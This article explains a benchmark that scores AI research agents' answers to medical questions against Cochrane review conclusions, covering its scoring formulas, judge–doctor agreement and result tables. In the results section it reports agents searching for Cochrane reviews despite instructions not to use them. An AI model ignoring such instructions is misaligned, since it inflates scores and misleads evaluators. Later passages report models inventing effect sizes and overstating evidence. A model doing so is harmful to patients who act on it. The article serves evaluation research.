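This asymmetry suits long answers. The authors' conclusions contain about 10.5 facts on average, while GPT-5.1's answers had about 53 when the reviews were blocked. If precision also used only the conclusions, most of those 53 facts would count as false positives even if they were accurate. Using the whole review for precision gives an answer credit for a correct detail that is in the review but not in the conclusions, and the answer loses no recall if it omits that detail. The review therefore serves as the separate list of acceptable facts suggested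 earlier for incomplete references, so nobody has to write one.

Jung and colleagues give the judge only the abstract and plain-language summary of each review, because the full text may be behind a paywall. The doctors who labelled facts to test the judge could read the full review. If a detail appears only in the body of the review, a doctor can mark it as supported but the judge has no evidence for it, so the published precision figures are probably somewhat too low.

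The precision formula also penalises contradictions. If an answer has $n$ facts, of which the review supports $S$ and contradicts $C$, then

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{S}{n}\left(1 - \frac{C}{n}\right)$$

Suppose an answer has 10 facts. The review supports 6, contradicts 2 and doesn't mention the other 2. Precision is 0.6 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.48. Ordinary precision would be 0.60, because it doesn't distinguish contradicted facts from unmentioned ones.

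The penalty is smallest for the worst answers because it is proportional to the share of supported facts. Two contradictions lower this answer's score by 0.12, but they would lower the score of an answer with only one supported fact by 0.02. The penalty also has little effect on the published scores. The reviews contradicted between 3.6% and 8.4% of the original systems' facts, so the penalty usually removes less than a tenth of the systems' precision. Most of the lost precision comes from facts that the review doesn't mention.

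### How well the doctors and the judge agreed

Two doctors labelled 129 facts for precision and 119 for recall in tests of 13 generated answers. A third doctor settled their disagreements. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, labelled the same facts. The table also gives κ, which measures agreement corrected for chance.

| | Same precision label | κ | Same recall label | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two doctors | 69.1% | 0.52 | 83.2% | 0.66 |
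| Judge and each doctor, average | 69.5% | 0.51 | 85.4% | 0.70 |

The doctors found precision harder to agree on than recall. Judging precision meant searching a full review and choosing among three labels, while recall needed only one paragraph and a yes or no. The labels "contradicted" and "unsupported" are also hard to tell apart, because the doctors' guidelines count an overstatement as a contradiction. If an answer goes further than the review, one doctor could call it contradicted and another unsupported.

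The judge agreed with the doctors about as often as they agreed with each other. This is a modest standard for precision, because the two doctors labeled three in ten facts differently. The judge matched the final labels on 83.0% of the precision facts and 90.3% of the recall facts.

These figures are probably a little high. For each task, Jung and colleagues tried 60 combinations of model, prompt, reasoning level and temperature (a setting that controls randomness), then reported the best one's score on the same facts they had used to choose it. For precision, the best combination used a temperature of 0.2. Changing only the temperature, to 0 or 1, lowered accuracy to 79% or 78%, a difference of five or six facts. More reasoning didn't help, and often made the judge worse.

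The judge underestimates recall. Its published error rates imply that it missed 9 of the 45 reference facts that the answers stated and wrongly accepted 2 of the other 68. Applying the earlier correction for judge errors raises a reported recall of 0.34 to about 0.41, although 45 facts are too few for a precise adjustment.

Some of the judge's errors come from matching medical terms too literally. One answer included the claim that antibiotics don't meaningfully shorten symptoms in children with acute upper respiratory infections or acute rhinosinusitis. The review reported no benefit for the common cold or for persistent acute purulent rhinitis. Both doctors accepted the claim, but the judge rejected it because the names of the condition and the outcome differed. A system that paraphrases medical terms freely could therefore score lower than one that uses Cochrane's wording.

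### Results on recent reviews

The main test used 268 reviews, all published after the latest training cutoff of the original models. The table shows six of the eight systems. Each F1 is the average of the F1 scores for individual reviews.

| System | Precision, open web | Recall, open web | F1, open web | Precision, reviews blocked | Recall, reviews blocked | F1, reviews blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
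| o3 Deep Research | 0.628 | 0.483 | 0.508 | 0.441 | 0.342 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 0.593 | 0.386 | 0.427 | 0.467 | 0.298 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.329 | 0.446 | 0.344 | 0.294 | 0.408 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.435 | 0.409 | 0.382 | 0.350 | 0.329 | 0.297 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 0.547 | 0.363 | 0.392 | 0.384 | 0.205 | 0.220 |
| DR Tulu | 0.308 | 0.178 | 0.175 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.145 |

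Blocking the reviews lowered every system's score, and o3 Deep Research lost a third of its F1. Jung and colleagues conclude that much of the open-web performance came from finding the published answer. Most of the systems had instructions not to use Cochrane reviews, but according to Jung and colleagues, the logs showed agents looking for them anyway. Some systems may therefore have scored higher on the open web partly because they ignored an instruction.

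With the reviews blocked, searching the web did little to improve scores. GPT-5.1's score fell from 0.332 without web access to 0.300 with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0.291 to 0.297. The models may have combined the evidence badly, or a Cochrane conclusion may depend on choices that are hard to reproduce without seeing the review, such as which trials to include and which outcomes to report.

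Newer models do better. In September 2026, the team tested seven of them on 185 reviews published since July 2025, again blocking the reference reviews. Five of the models are shown here.

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.411 | 0.440 | 0.450 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.324 | 0.284 | 0.463 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.323 | 0.329 | 0.402 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.312 | 0.264 | 0.481 |
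| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.299 | 0.300 | 0.372 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's precision is almost the same as o3 Deep Research's, so its higher F1 comes from covering more of the reference. The two models answered questions from different sets of reviews, so this comparison is approximate. The project's live dashboard, SciConBench, addresses this problem by scoring each new model on a fixed core set as well as on recent reviews.

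#### The authors' own conclusions

Jung and colleagues estimated the highest attainable score by submitting the original conclusions of 100 reviews as the answers. These got an F1 of 0.95, which shows that the extraction and judging steps lower the score only slightly when the answer and the reference are the same text.

An independent expert who reached the same conclusions in different words would probably score below 0.95, and one who emphasised different outcomes would score lower still. The judge missed a fifth of the stated facts in ordinary answers, but it had no paraphrases to miss when it gave the score of 0.95. Jung and colleagues call 0.95 an upper bound, not a human baseline, so the distance from 0.411 to 0.95 probably overstates how far GPT-6.1 Sol is from an expert.

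#### Tools that people already use

The team also put the 268 questions to two Google search features and to OpenEvidence, a service for doctors. None of the reviews were blocked.

| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 | Contradicted facts | Answers with a contradicted fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overview | 0.508 | 0.367 | 0.384 | 5.5% | 56.3% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.443 | 0.380 | 0.361 | 6.2% | 59.0% |
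| OpenEvidence | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 | 3.0% | 50.8% |

OpenEvidence did about as well as o3 Deep Research with open web access. Its answers covered only about half of the reference facts, and half of the answers contained at least one fact that the judge labelled as contradicted.

Jung and colleagues blame these failures on how the tools combined the evidence, since the reviews were available online. But the team collected only the tools' answers, and the tools may not have read every review, so poor searching could explain some of the failures. The questions also asked for a paragraph on the strengths and limits of the evidence, so the scores may not apply to the shorter questions people usually type.

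### What F1 and the contradiction rate hide

With the reviews blocked, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same F1 (0.300 and 0.297) but wrote very different answers. GPT-5.1 averaged 53 facts per answer and covered more of the reference (0.408 against 0.329). Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 35 facts, and the reviews supported a larger share of them (0.350 against 0.294). Someone who plans to check every statement might prefer GPT-5.1's coverage, while someone who will act on the answer directly has more reason to prefer Claude Sonnet 4.5's precision. Among the newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall and the lowest precision, which can't be seen from its middling F1.

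Longer answers generally had higher recall and lower precision. Jung and colleagues conclude that F1 is robust to length because these two effects offset each other. But they don't always cancel out, because guessing can raise F1 here too. Suppose an answer has 30 facts, of which the review supports 12, and it covers 3 of the 10 reference facts. If nothing is contradicted, precision is 0.40, recall is 0.30 and F1 is 0.34. The system then adds 20 facts. The review supports only 5 of them, but they cover one more reference fact. Precision falls to 17/50, or 0.34, but recall rises to 0.40 and F1 rises to 0.37.

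Length has an even stronger effect on the share of answers that contain a contradiction. Across the original systems, this share ranged from 44.8% for DR Tulu with the reviews blocked to 84.0% for GPT-5.1 with open web access. Yet the reviews contradicted 5.3% of DR Tulu's facts and 4.3% of GPT-5.1's. DR Tulu looks safer by the share of answers with a contradiction because its answers averaged 16 facts, compared with 54 for GPT-5.1.

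Judge errors also add up in long answers. If a judge wrongly labelled just 2% of facts as contradicted, and its errors were independent, about two thirds of answers with 53 facts would appear to contain a contradiction even if none did. The doctors' test set had only 19 contradicted facts, too few to measure such a small error rate. The share of contradicted facts is therefore a better basis for comparing systems than the share of answers with at least one contradiction.

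### Medical errors and a strict reference

For o3 Deep Research with the reviews blocked, the judge labelled 45.0% of the facts supported, 48.7% not supported and 6.3% contradicted. Only the contradicted facts conflict with the review, so a precision of 0.441 doesn't mean that more than half of an answer is wrong. The unsupported facts could include correct results from a trial that the abstract doesn't mention, but the study didn't check how many were true.

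Some of the added facts were certainly not harmless. Jung and colleagues read 20 logs of how models had produced their answers, and in 18 they found errors in how the models combined the evidence. These included precise effect sizes that appeared in none of the retrieved sources, and claims that a treatment worked when the evidence was very uncertain.

Low recall also has several causes. Answers often reported the main outcomes, such as deaths or pain, but left out others that matter to patients, such as quality of life. The judge also requires an answer to match the reference's comparison, time frame and degree of certainty when the reference fact includes them. If the reference fact is that a treatment "may slightly improve" an outcome, an answer that says the treatment improves it gets no credit for that fact. This strictness is reasonable in medicine, where the size and certainty of an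 effect can decide whether a treatment is worthwhile, but it gives such an answer the same recall as one that never mentions the outcome.

Even the contradictions need to be read. In one, Gemini 3 Pro generated the claim that there is high-quality evidence that the DASH diet, an eating plan for lowering blood pressure, helps prevent cardiovascular disease. The Cochrane review found the effect on major outcomes such as heart attacks and strokes inconclusive, with evidence of low or very low certainty. A reader could act on this serious overstatement.

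Another example, about people with bleeding in the brain, is less clear. o3 Deep Research wrote that large trials and meta-analyses had found no significant improvement in survival or recovery from early open surgery. The review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. Jung and colleagues classify this as getting the direction of the effect wrong. But early open surgery is only one way to remove a clot, so both statements could be true. If so, the answer omitted the other kinds of surgery rather than making a false claim.
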